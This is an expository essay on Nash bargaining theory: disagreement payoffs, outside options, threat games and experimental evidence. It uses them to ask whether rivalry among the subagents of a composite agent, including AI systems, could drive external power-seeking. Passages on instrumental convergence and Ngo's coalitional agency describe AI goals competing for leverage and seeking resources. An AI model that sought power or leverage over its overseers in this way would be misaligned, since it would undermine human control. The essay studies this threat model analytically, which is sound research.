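# Internal Competition for Bargaining Leverage and External Power-Seeking

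## The question, and the bargaining theory it rests on

Several theories of agency describe an agent as a group of parties with different goals who bargain over what the agent will do. The usual example is a person with conflicting wishes, but writers also describe firms, states and AI systems this way. Such an agent is a *composite agent*, and the parties are its *members* (much of the literature says "subagents"). In standard bargaining theory, what a party gets from an agreement depends partly on what it would get without one. Each member therefore has a reason to improve its own prospects in case bargaining fails, or to worsen the others'. The question is whether this could lead the whole agent to engage in *external power-seeking*, which means acquiring resources or control outside itself.

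The researcher Scott Garrabrant gave a small example in a series of posts on "geometric rationality" in late 2022. Two thirds of a person wants to save the world, and one third wants to play video games. The world-saving part first reasons that because two thirds is more than one third, all the time should go to saving the world. But the two parts end up bargaining, and the person spends two thirds of the time on saving the world and one third on games.

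To derive that split, let *t* be the fraction of time that goes to saving the world, and suppose that each part values only its own time and gets nothing without a deal. Adding the two parts' satisfaction, weighted by size, gives (2/3)*t* + (1/3)(1 − *t*). This sum is largest at *t* = 1, which is the first proposal again, where the gamer gets nothing. Multiplying instead, with the weights as exponents, gives *t*^(2/3) · (1 − *t*)^(1/3). This product is zero if either part gets nothing, and it peaks at *t* = 2/3.

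### Nash's bargaining problem

The product rule comes from *The Bargaining Problem*, in which the mathematician John Nash (1950) considered two people who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, and worked out how much each should expect to gain. Each person has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average number. Each possible agreement is then a point on a graph, with one person's utility on each axis. The set of these points has no dents, because the two can agree to choose between any two agreements by tossing a weighted coin, and so reach any point on the line between them. Another point represents what happens if they don't cooperate.

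That last point is the *disagreement point*, and each member's entry in it is that member's *disagreement payoff*. The disagreement point differs in kind from every other point on the graph because an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any single bargainer can cause disagreement by refusing (Kıbrıs, 2008, *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*).

A *division rule* turns the set of possible outcomes and the disagreement point into an outcome for each member. The weighted form of Nash's rule picks the outcome that solves

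$$\max_{u \in S,\; u \ge d}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - d_i)^{w_i}$$

Here *S* is the set of possible outcomes, $u_i$ is the utility member *i* gets from an outcome, and $d_i$ is that member's disagreement payoff. The difference $u_i - d_i$ is what the member gains by agreeing. The exponent $w_i$ is the member's *bargaining weight*, which sets how strongly its gain counts, independently of *d*. The weights add up to 1. The symbol ∏ means that the members' terms are multiplied together. The condition $u \ge d$ rules out any deal that leaves a member worse off than no deal. With equal weights, the formula gives the *Nash bargaining solution*.

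Maximizing the product of the gains can mean accepting a slightly smaller total gain to help the party who is gaining less, as Nash's own example shows. Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities that Nash assigns to these goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at only 1, so handing it over lowers the total gain from 18 to 17. But if Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, with a product of 56.

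Why multiply, though? Nash's answer was to write down conditions that any reasonable outcome should meet and to prove that only this rule meets them. In the now usual list there are four:

- *Pareto optimality*: the bargainers never settle on an outcome if another would make one of them better off and none worse off.
- *Symmetry*: if the situation looks exactly the same from each bargainer's side, they all get the same.
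- *Scale invariance*: a change in the units or the zero point of one bargainer's utility numbers makes no difference to the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some options that nobody chose disappear, the bargainers still choose what they chose before.

Scale invariance is the easiest to misread. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1. If the country's utility equals the tariff and the Union's equals one minus the tariff, they settle on 1/2. Doubling all of the Union's utility numbers doesn't change its preferences, so the tariff stays at 1/2. If instead the country becomes averse to risk, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, its preferences among gambles do change, and the agreed tariff falls to 1/3, which is worse for the country.

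(Textbooks count the conditions differently. Nash listed three, because the freedom to rescale was already part of the definition of utility. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, has five, the extra one being that nobody accepts less than their disagreement payoff.)

The proof for two people starts by rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and the point with the highest product is at (1, 1). No agreement can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of it into (1, 1) would push the product above 1. The set of possible agreements therefore fits inside a larger symmetric region bounded by the line where the utilities sum to 2. In that region, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). Shrinking back to the original set removes only options that were not chosen, so (1, 1) is the solution there too.

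Dropping the symmetry axiom while keeping the others allows weighted rules. Kıbrıs describes the weights as bargaining power, but the axioms don't determine them, so the user of the theory has to get them from elsewhere. In Garrabrant's example, they are the sizes of the two parts. The argument about power-seeking concerns the disagreement payoffs, *d*, but the example sets both to zero, so they drop out of the formula and only the weights represent the parts' leverage.

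### Members and what they fall back on

The choice of who counts as a member can change the result even when the total weights stay the same. In a fuller version of the example, Garrabrant's person might be in any of five kinds of world, and an hour of effort in world 5 does five times as much to save the world as an hour in world 1. The members strike one bargain that covers all five worlds. If a single game-playing member with weight 1/3 cares only about total hours of play, the person plays all day in worlds 1 and 2 and never in the other three. Garrabrant thinks this misrepresents the wish to play, since someone who wants to play a game wants to play it in the world they are in. He therefore splits the gamer into five members, one per world, each with weight 1/15. The fraction of the day spent on saving the world then becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 in worlds 1 through 5.

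Splitting matters in this case because the pieces have different goals. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat the moral theories a person half-believes as the bargainers, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. They point out that splitting a theory into two identical copies has no effect, because the copies' exponents add up to the original one.

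The members of a composite agent also need some reason to stay together. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formal condition for this. In its model, a member's beliefs also encode what it values, and a group is "unanimously compositional" if every member expects at least as much welfare under the group's combined beliefs as under its own. This is similar to the condition $u \ge d$ above, with a member's expected welfare under its own beliefs in place of its disagreement payoff.

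Two traders who fail to agree keep their goods, but in general there are several candidates for the disagreement payoff. Narahari lists three: the payoff a player can guarantee even against an opponent bent on hurting it, the payoffs from an obvious equilibrium of uncooperative play, and payoffs derived from the threats that each side would rationally make. A member may also have an *outside option*, which is what it can get by leaving the negotiation for good. A member's *fallback position* covers both its disagreement payoff and its outside option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt remark that there may be no fact about what the fallback is for moral theories, and the same may be true for parts of a single mind.

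They can accept this because they want advice on how to act and may pick whichever disagreement point yields the best advice. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining rule to describe what bargainers will do and using it to recommend an outcome, as an arbitrator would. The argument about power-seeking needs something closer to the descriptive use, because a member can't act to improve a disagreement point that a philosopher stipulates.

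Nash's 1950 paper does not cover this either. It deals only with what Nash calls the simpler case, in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. It includes no threats and takes the disagreement point as given.

### The argument in four links

Once members can move the disagreement point, the argument runs as follows.

1. A better fallback position brings a member a larger share of the *surplus* (what agreement yields beyond the sum of the disagreement payoffs) or of the total.
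2. Members can change fallback positions, their own or one another's, and it pays them to do so.
3. Some of the cheapest ways of doing so lie outside the composite agent.
4. The members cannot agree to stop.

*Leverage* is anything that raises a member's share through links 1 and 2. Link 3 turns the search for leverage into external power-seeking. Without link 4, the members would have every reason to call off the search, because much of what one member gains from it is another's loss.

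Each link can fail while the others hold. The first depends on the division rule. Suppose a person always gives two thirds of their time to one project and one third to another out of habit, regardless of what would happen if the habit broke down. Then neither of the person's two parts has anything to gain from a better fallback.

The second fails if members have no means of acting on their own, or no interest in acting. A reader of *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, an essay that treats a person's preferences as rivals for power, offered the case of someone who wakes up with a hangover. The wish to be productive has a reason to bind the person never to drink again. The wish to have fun cares only about tonight, so it doesn't fight back. Here one member works on the other's position and the other does nothing in return. (The reader adds that people go on drinking for years, perhaps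 because the wish for fun isn't quite so short-sighted.)

The same essay has an example in which link 3 looks weak. Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good son, and his family cooks him chicken for Christmas. Whichever preference loses makes Bob feel guilty, and the guilt keeps that preference in his mind until he makes amends. The essay treats this as a grab for power inside Bob, with the preferences competing for his attention. If attention is the easiest thing to compete for, the competition can stay inside him. Bob may well donate to an animal charity after eating the chicken, but he does so to satisfy the losing preference, and the donation doesn't improve that preference's fallback in the next dispute.

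Richard Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency*, which models an AI's goals as self-interested subagents, describes a case that points the other way. A subagent that shares human aims might gain influence over the rest because it could easily warn humans about them, even if it never does, so its strength inside the system would come from people outside it. Ngo assumes more generally that outside incentives affect both the goals' bargaining positions and how easily they can make binding agreements. He is unsure about the second effect, which is link 4. With nobody outside to enforce a deal, later versions of an agent may face heavy pressure to break promises that earlier versions made. Ngo hopes that agents might converge on honoring their past selves' commitments, since all of them gain from it, and calls the whole picture speculative.

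### How this differs from the familiar reason to seek power

A much better-known argument that capable agents will seek power does not depend on rivalry. Resources, information and staying in operation help with almost any goal, so an agent will tend to want them whatever else it wants. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits Omohundro and Bostrom as its main advocates. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, and finds that power, on several definitions, is more likely than not to be worth pursuing. This result is of limited use for predicting what an agent will do, because often nobody can tell which of two options carries more power without knowing what the agent wants. Predictions improve when the agent could gain something close to absolute power.

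This familiar reason applies to an agent with a single goal and to a composite agent whose members agree about everything, but the reason from rivalry applies to neither. The familiar reason also favours whatever is useful to the whole, while rivalry favours what one member could keep, even when the whole gains nothing or loses. Suppose a law firm has more work than it can handle, so it has no use for another client. A partner could still improve her fallback position by bringing in a client who would follow her if the firm broke up, and she may get a larger share of the profits for it even if the client never leaves.

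The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a firm collecting clients looks much the same either way. One could check whether one member would keep the gains after a break-up, or whether the firm collects clients more slowly once the members' shares no longer depend on their fallbacks.

A recent criticism of the familiar argument also applies to this one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help most goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if nobody were looking, since Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Links 1 to 3 could likewise show that leverage is useful to a member without showing that the member will seek it. A member that also cares how the others fare may not. However, Thorstad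 thinks having several goals helps hold an agent back from power, while the argument from rivalry treats several goals as the source of power-seeking. Which effect is larger will depend on whether the goals restrain one another or compete for position.

Thorstad's other distinction is about degree. Wanting a monthly salary is far from wanting control over humanity, and an argument for the first doesn't support the second. The four links have the same gap, because a member has reason to add to its leverage only until the drawbacks of gaining more outweigh the benefits, and the links don't establish where that point is.

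## How a fallback position changes a member's share

The first step of the argument is that a better fallback brings a larger share. This is easiest to check when members can transfer payoff to one another without loss, as people can with money. Suppose two partners in a law firm have a joint income of *S* and must agree on shares $x_1$ and $x_2$ that add up to *S*. If they fail to agree, each works alone and earns her disagreement payoff, $d_1$ or $d_2$. The weighted Nash rule selects the shares that maximize $(x_1-d_1)^{w_1}(x_2-d_2)^{w_2}$.

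Moving a small amount from partner 2 to partner 1 raises the logarithm of this product at the rate $w_1/(x_1-d_1)$ and lowers it at the rate $w_2/(x_2-d_2)$. At the maximum the two rates are equal, so the partners' gains are in the ratio $w_1 : w_2$. Since the gains add up to the surplus, $S - d_1 - d_2$, and the weights add up to 1,

$$x_1 = d_1 + w_1\,(S - d_1 - d_2)$$

Each partner gets her disagreement payoff plus a fraction of the surplus equal to her weight.

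Suppose the firm earns 100, each partner could earn 20 alone, and the weights are equal. The surplus is 60, and each partner takes half of it, for a total of 20 + 30 = 50. Now the first partner builds a list of clients who would follow her if the firm broke up, which raises what she could earn alone to 40. The surplus falls to 40, so she gets 40 + 20 = 60 and the other partner gets 20 + 20 = 40. No client has left and the firm still earns 100, so her extra 10 comes entirely from the other partner's share.

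She added 20 to her fallback and gained only 10, because a better fallback also shrinks the surplus she shares in. In general, raising $d_1$ by one unit gives her that unit but reduces her part of the surplus by $w_1$, for a net gain of $1 - w_1$. Lowering $d_2$ by one unit enlarges the surplus and gives her $w_1$. The two gains always sum to 1, so a partner with a weight of 1/5 gains 0.8 from a unit added to her own fallback and 0.2 from a unit taken off the other's. Members with little bargaining weight therefore gain more from improving their own fallback than from damaging someone else's, and the reverse is true for members with a lot of weight.

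A unit added to the firm's joint income gives partner 1 only $w_1$. With equal weights, she is indifferent between a unit of joint income and a unit of private fallback, even though only the joint income makes the firm richer. With a weight of 1/5, a unit of fallback is worth four times as much to her as a unit of joint income.

With more than two members, the formula becomes $x_i = d_i + w_i(S - \sum_j d_j)$. In a group of ten equals, a member keeps 0.9 of each unit added to its own fallback and gains 0.1 from each unit taken from one rival's fallback. The formula assumes that a single refusal sends everyone back to their disagreement payoffs. If the other nine could carry on without the tenth, its refusal would do less harm, and the formula would overstate what that member can get.

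### Payoffs that cannot change hands

Members often can't transfer gains to one another, as with a wish to play games and a wish to save the world, and there may be no common unit in which to compare their gains. The formula then no longer applies, but for two members under Nash's rule, raising $d_1$ still moves the agreement in member 1's favor. The higher fallback makes member 1's gain smaller, so an addition to that gain increases the product of the gains by a larger proportion. The exception is when the set of possible agreements has a sharp corner, such as when only one deal is worth making. For example, if two founders can only run a company as equals or close it, a better fallback doesn't help either of them until it is good enough to make closing attractive.

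The effect can also be larger than the formula suggests. Suppose the candidate country in the tariff negotiation from Kıbrıs acquires a fallback worth as much to it as a tariff of 1/4. If the country is risk-neutral, the agreed tariff rises from 1/2 to 5/8, and the gain is half the value of the fallback, as in the law firm. If it is risk-averse, with the square root of the tariff as its utility, the tariff rises from 1/3 to about 0.59, and the gain slightly exceeds the value of the fallback. The risk-averse country gains more because it had been accepting a poor deal for fear of ending up with nothing, and the fallback removes much of that fear.

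Other division rules differ in whether the fallback counts. Kıbrıs covers two well-known alternatives to Nash's rule that also measure gains from the disagreement point. The egalitarian rule gives every member the same gain, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives every member the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of utilities, ignores the disagreement point and can leave a member worse off than with no deal. Restricting the rule to agreements that nobody would refuse prevents this.

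In Garrabrant's example, the gamer got no time under the unrepaired rule. If it could get a tenth of the time without a deal, the repaired rule would give it exactly a tenth. Raising that fallback to a fifth would raise its share to exactly a fifth, so the gamer gets the full value of its fallback but none of the surplus.

### Leaving the negotiation

So far each partner has had one fallback, but partners can fail to agree in several ways. They may keep quarreling, something may end the talks, or one of them may walk out. Walking out has different effects from the other two, and explaining why requires a model of the bargaining itself.

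The standard model is a game of alternating offers. Partner 1 proposes a division of 100, and partner 2 either accepts it or refuses and makes a counterproposal one period later. The partners earn nothing in the meantime, and each period of delay multiplies the value of any deal by a number *δ* slightly below 1. The proposer only has to offer the other partner as much as refusing and proposing next would be worth to her. So if the proposer's share is *x*, the other's is *δx*, and the two add up to 100. This gives *x* = 100/(1 + *δ*), which approaches 50 as the delay between offers shrinks to zero.

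Now suppose another firm offers partner 2 a job worth 40, which she can take whenever she has just refused one of partner 1's offers. Partner 1 has no reason to believe a threat to leave, since she would get about 50 by staying, so the job offer doesn't change the deal. If the job is worth 60, she really would leave for it, so partner 1 has to offer her 60. He keeps 40, which is better than the nothing he would get if she left. This is the *outside option principle*: an outside option affects the deal only if it is better than what its holder would have got anyway, and then the holder gets just the value of the option.

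If the share formula treated the job offer as a disagreement payoff, partner 2 would get 70 with the offer of 40 and 80 with the offer of 60. Raising an outside option from 10 to 45 adds nothing to its holder's share. Above 50, each further unit adds a full unit to the share, whereas each unit of a disagreement payoff adds half a unit at equal weights. A member with a poor outside option therefore has no reason to improve it slightly, but may have reason to improve it greatly.

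*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects games of this kind to Nash's rule. The bargainers want to settle because they are impatient in one model and because the talks might break down in the other. As either motive becomes very weak, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, provided the disagreement point is chosen to suit the model.

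Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain how to choose it. They distinguish what the bargainers get while an impasse lasts, what they get if some outside event ends the talks, and what they get if one of them leaves. Leave the third aside and set impasse payoffs to zero. If an outside event would leave member *i* with $b_i$, its entry in the disagreement point is

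$$d_i = \frac{\lambda\, b_i}{\lambda + \rho_i}$$

Here *λ* is the rate at which such events occur and $\rho_i$ is the rate at which member *i* discounts the future. Suppose that a breakdown would leave partner 1 with 40 and partner 2 with nothing, and that they are equally patient. If breakdown is the main worry (*λ* is much larger than *ρ*), the full 40 counts and partner 1 gets 70. If *λ* equals *ρ*, half of it counts and she gets 60. If impatience is the main worry, she gets 50. The same 40 can therefore raise her share by 20, 10 or nothing, depending on how the risk of breakdown compares with the partners' impatience. It would also add nothing if it were the value of a job she could take only by leaving the partnership.

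The same analysis determines the bargaining weights, which the axioms leave open. The weights are proportional to $1/(\lambda + \rho_i)$. When breakdown is unlikely, a member who discounts the future half as fast as the other gets two thirds of the surplus, so patience itself strengthens a member's position. For wage talks during a strike, Binmore and colleagues recommend using what each side receives while the strike lasts as the disagreement point. On this view, a union's strike fund strengthens its members' position even if no other employer would hire them.

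Members of a composite agent differ in which kind of leverage they could use. A partner can leave a law firm, and a province can sometimes leave a state, but a person's wish to play games can't leave the person. If it has any leverage, that comes from what the person does by default while undecided.

The outside option principle is fairly fragile, though. It depends on a member being able to leave only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to improve it. Binmore and colleagues describe a variant in which a bargainer can leave as soon as the other refuses. This variant has several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in only some of them. The prediction also stops being unique when a third bargainer joins. If three players take turns to propose and a one-period delay reduces the value of a deal by at most half, any division can be an equilibrium. For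 a composite agent with many members, then, alternating offers alone don't determine how much a fallback changes the shares.

### Can power affect only the fallback?

The share formula treats the disagreement payoffs and the weights as separate quantities, and standard theory does not link them. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, object that if one side would do better in a fight, its strength should also affect how the two sides divide what they save by not fighting.

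In one example, two siblings must divide an inheritance of ten euros. If they went to court, legal fees would take seven euros, and the sibling with the more influential lawyer would get two of the remaining three. The disagreement payoffs are therefore 2 and 1. Nash's rule with equal weights splits the seven euros saved by settling evenly, so the sibling with the more influential lawyer gets 5.5 euros and the other gets 4.5.

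Esteban and Sákovics think the siblings would reason in stages. The stronger sibling is sure of at least 2 euros and the weaker of at least 1, so they can settle that much at once and dispute only the other seven. If they took those seven euros to court, the stronger sibling would again get twice as much as the weaker one, so they can settle a further part in the same proportion, and so on until nothing is left to dispute. The stronger sibling ends up with 20/3 euros and the weaker with 10/3, or about 6.67 and 3.33.

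When each side would win a constant proportion of whatever is at stake, and the two can transfer payoffs freely, this result equals the weighted Nash solution with weights proportional to the disagreement payoffs. Here the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so the stronger sibling gets 2 + (2/3) × 7 = 20/3. A member that improves its fallback therefore also raises its weight. If the stronger sibling hired a better lawyer and would now get three euros in court, while the other would still get one, Nash's rule with equal weights would raise the stronger sibling's share by 0.5, from 5.5 to 6. The rule of Esteban and Sákovics would raise it by about 0.83, to 7.5. If they are right, Nash's rule with equal weights understates how much a member gains by improving its fallback.

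The reward depends on the kind of leverage, because the better lawyer would help at every stage of the dispute, whereas a single windfall would not. The reasoning in stages also applies only if some money would be left after a fight. If going to court would use up all ten euros, the siblings would have no first part to settle.

Esteban and Sákovics accept that disagreement payoffs are just outside options when a shopper in a bazaar can go to the next stall. Their theory is meant for parties who remain in contact after failing to agree, such as neighboring countries. That description fits many composite agents. It is harder to accept the assumption that the siblings would respect each partial settlement while fighting over the rest. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes keep agreements not to bomb civilians. But members who cannot hold one another to a partial settlement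 may not get past the first stage.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists used to put outside options into the Nash formula as disagreement payoffs. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this conventional method against the outside option principle in *An Outside Option Experiment*. In the law firm, a member with a job offer worth 40 would get 70 under the conventional method and 50 under the principle. The principle predicted the subjects' behavior well compared with the conventional method.

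A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016) studied agreements enforced only by the parties' honesty. Their models assume that people keep their word but find it hard to resist temptation. They adapted two rules to this setting, each in two ways. "Split-the-difference" divides equally whatever exceeds the fallbacks, and "deal-me-out" divides the whole equally unless someone would do better outside. One version of deal-me-out clearly performed best of the four.

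In theory, a bargainer's share rises by half a unit for each unit added to their disagreement payoff. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain with changing opponents over a known sum, with randomly drawn disagreement payoffs that both sides could see. Subjects responded to both their own and their opponent's disagreement payoffs in the predicted direction, but only about half as much as predicted. Moderate changes in the stakes made no difference.

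Risk aversion can't account for this. Anbarci and Feltovich found that in the standard models, the two effects still sum to exactly 1 if each bargainer's aversion to a gamble of a given size doesn't vary with wealth. If instead either bargainer's aversion to gambling a given proportion of their wealth stays constant, the sum is at least 1. The tariff example, in which the fallback was worth more to the risk-averse country, falls under the second case. A simple model in which people also care about what the other person gets fits the results better.

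In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) looked for conditions under which people would fully use their position. They recruited 176 people, mostly students, at the University of Aberdeen. Before bargaining over £10, each subject spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers. Each string added 15 pence to the subject's fallback, the amount they would receive if the pair failed to agree. One person in each pair had shorter strings and so usually earned a better fallback. In about a quarter of the pairs, that person's fallback exceeded £5, so an equal split would have given them less than not agreeing.

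About half of the subjects bargained in pairs by each making a single demand at the same time. If the two demands totalled more than £10, both subjects got only their disagreement payoffs. The other subjects had about two minutes to exchange offers freely. For pairs that reached agreement, the table shows the response to both fallbacks together as a percentage of the predicted response.

| How the pair bargained | Neither fallback above half | One fallback above half |
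|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | 25% | 72% |
| Free exchange of offers | 68% | 87% |

Only the 87% is statistically compatible with a full response, with a confidence interval from 72% to 102%. The low figures come largely from the appeal of equal division. When neither fallback was above half, 54% of agreements reached through single demands and 42% of those reached through free offers were equal splits. When one fallback was above half, only 5% and 8% were. Equal division also has a practical appeal under single demands, because two people who can't communicate need an obvious number to settle on.

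Earlier experiments that Anbarci and Feltovich review produced results in a similar range. Fischer, Güth and Pull used eleven pairs of disagreement payoffs and found about three quarters of the predicted response. Kahn and Murnighan varied several sources of bargaining power at once, including outside options, and found between 48% and 88% of the predicted response, depending on which offers or payoffs are used.

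The most extreme case comes from Hoffman and Spitzer, whose subjects bargained face to face and signed a joint record of their agreement. Many pairs split the money equally, even though one of the two could have had about 80% of it by refusing. A second experiment made subjects earn the better position in a game and told them that using it was acceptable. The favored subjects still received less on average than they could have had by refusing. The lack of anonymity probably contributed a lot to these results.

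These results support the first link, although an ordinary improvement in a member's fallback may raise that member's share by much less than the formula implies, particularly if the members know each other and think equal shares are fair. An improvement that takes the fallback above an equal share brings nearly the full amount. The outside option principle also ties gains to fallbacks above an equal share, but for a different reason, which is that a threat to leave for less is not credible.

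The Aberdeen data help to separate the two explanations. In the free exchange of offers, either subject could end the talks at any time and collect the disagreement payoff, much like an outside option. If the outside option principle had applied, fallbacks below half would have had no effect, but the response was about two thirds of Nash's prediction. The likely reason is the deadline. When time ran out, both subjects received their disagreement payoffs even if neither had ended the talks, so a subject with a good fallback could wait.

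How far this applies to composite agents depends on whether their members have something like a norm of equal division. Business partners may well have one, but it is much less obvious that two conflicting wishes do. Without such a norm, the discount Anbarci and Feltovich measured might not apply, and the plain formula would be the better guide.

### The British child benefit reform

A married couple is closer to a composite agent than strangers who bargain for minutes in a laboratory, because the couple makes many joint decisions over many years. If a couple acted as a single agent with a shared budget, their purchases would depend on their total income, not on which of them received it. Economists call this *income pooling*.

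Whether a wife's own income changes what her family buys is hard to test, because a wife who earns more may differ from other wives in many ways that also affect the family's purchases. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, avoided this problem by studying a British reform of the late 1970s that transferred a substantial child allowance to wives. The couples had not chosen the change, which altered who received the money. Spending on children's clothing rose after the reform, contrary to what income pooling implies.

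Later research used data on individual households, covered a wider range of goods, and confirmed the result. Children and mothers benefited at the expense of fathers. Married couples without children, whom the reform did not affect, showed no similar shift, so a general change in shopping habits is a less likely explanation.

The reform may have worked through the disagreement payoff rather than the outside option. If a mother would have received the allowance after a divorce under either system, the reform changed how much money each spouse had while they lived together without agreeing, but didn't make leaving more attractive. The outcome would then be expected if couples who disagree fall back on quarrelling at home rather than on divorce.

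The household evidence could have other explanations, however. The reform also replaced a tax credit with a direct payment, and people may treat a visible payment labeled for children differently from slightly lower taxes. Husbands and wives may also just spend the money they each receive, without bargaining over it. Either explanation could account for the failure of income pooling even if no one's share depended on what would happen if the couple failed to agree. The household results are therefore good evidence that it matters which member holds a resource, but weaker evidence for the particular mechanism in the share formula.

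The effect could also fade as new couples form. People who marry after such a reform know who will receive the allowance and can set the terms of their marriage accordingly. A husband might agree to put less of his own income toward the children. If so, the reform would shift resources within marriages that predate it and leave later ones much as they would have been.

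## Gaining by threatening the other members

The law partner who built up a loyal client list raised her share by improving her own fallback. With equal weights, she could also have gained half a unit for each unit she took off the other partner's fallback. A *threat* is an action that a member plans to take if talks fail, chosen because it hurts the other side. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too, and the other side can make threats of its own. We therefore need a model in which both sides choose what they would do if talks failed to see who gains.

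Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, provided one, three years after the paper that took the disagreement point as given.

### Nash's game of threats

*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the game in two stages. First, each side independently commits to an action it will take if there is no agreement. These actions determine the disagreement point. The two sides then divide what they can produce together according to the Nash bargaining solution, using that point as the baseline. If they agree, neither carries out its threat.

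Nash derived this division from a model of the second stage, in which both sides name a demand at the same time and the threats take effect if the demands add up to more than is available. Many pairs of demands could be equilibria, so Nash supposed that the two sides are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, explains why this helps. When payoffs are in money, a side that asks for one more unit gets it if the demands are compatible, but also makes a breakdown a little more likely. The added risk is the same whichever side asks for more, and in a breakdown each side loses its whole gain over its threat payoff. Both can therefore be content with their demands only if their gains are equal.

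With equal weights and payoffs that can change hands, the share formula gives the first side this much of a joint total *S*:

$$x_1 = \tfrac{S}{2} + \tfrac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

The threats affect only the last term. The first side wants the difference $d_1 - d_2$ to be as large as possible and the second wants it to be as small as possible, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. The first side can guarantee a difference of at least *v*, the value of the game, and the second can keep the difference from exceeding *v*, though either may have to choose its action at random to do so. The first side gets *S*/2 + *v*/2 and the second gets *S*/2 − *v*/2.

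Suppose the two partners can earn 10 together. If the firm breaks up, each can either do their own work or sabotage the other's, for instance by suing. The table lists the first partner's payoff first.

| What they would do in a break-up | Payoffs in a break-up | Division of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 3, 3 | 5, 5 |
| First sabotages, second works | 2, 0 | 6, 4 |
| First works, second sabotages | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
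| Both sabotage | 0, −1 | 5.5, 4.5 |

If the partners actually broke up, each would do better by working, whatever the other did. If both therefore plan to work, the disagreement point is (3, 3) and they split the 10 equally.

But the first partner can do better by committing to sabotage if they break up. She would then lose 1 in a break-up and the second partner would lose 3, so her threat moves the division to 6 and 4. If he commits to sabotage as well, he would lose another 1 and she would lose another 2, so his threat wins him back 0.5. She still has no reason to withdraw her threat, because the division would then return to 5 and 5. So both commit to sabotage, *v* is 1, and she gets 5.5 to his 4.5. She gains half a unit by committing to a plan that would leave her with nothing in a break-up, when working would have brought her 2.

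More generally, a threat that would hurt its maker by *c* and the other side by *h* changes the maker's share by $w_1 h - w_2 c$. With equal weights, a member gains by threatening anything that would hurt the other side more than it would hurt the member itself. A member with a weight of 4/5 can gain even from a threat that would hurt it nearly four times as much as its target.

### The cooperative-competitive value

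Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, arrive at the same division by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so their interests are opposed. The two parts add up to the original payoffs. The *cooperative-competitive value*, or CoCo value, is the highest payoff in the cooperative part plus the minimax value of the competitive part. They point out that earlier solutions by Nash, Raiffa and Selten give the same result when the players can pay each other.

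They illustrate it with two hot-dog vendors, who can each sell at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Acting separately, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first sold at the beach and the second at the airport. The competitive part is worth $100 to the first vendor, so the CoCo value gives them $440 and $240. The first vendor makes $600 at the beach and pays the second $160 to reach this split.

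The threat behind this division is fairly mild, since each vendor threatens only to go to the beach, which they would do anyway. However, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor argues in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that in richer settings, adopting the CoCo value gives everyone an incentive to invent worse and worse ways to hurt the others, to influence negotiations rather than to use them. For example, if one player gains an option that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first player can demand $500 for not using it.

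The $500 follows from the share formula, with *h* = 1,000 and *c* = 0. The first player would be willing to spend up to that amount to acquire the option. Any such spending is a pure loss to the pair, because the option adds nothing to what they can produce together.

With more than two members, the gain from such an option depends on what groups of members can do without the rest. The share formula assumes that one refusal ends all cooperation. Under that formula, if one of ten equal members could cost each of the others $100 at no cost to itself, it would gain a tenth of the $900 total, or $90.

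*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) studies a value for any number of players that reflects their ability to threaten one another. The calculation covers every way of splitting the members into two camps, each of which tries to maximize its own total minus the other camp's. A member's value is the average of this difference over the camps it could belong to, with each size of camp counting equally. If the victims have no defense, the member with the harmful option gains $450 under this value, $50 from each of the others. This is five times the gain under the share formula, so the size of a group doesn't necessarily make threats within it unprofitable.

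### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In the partners' example, the first partner can gain from her threat only if the second believes she would act against her own interest after a break-up. Nash saw that his model needed something to guarantee this. In a passage Serrano quotes, Nash writes that "we need a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments."

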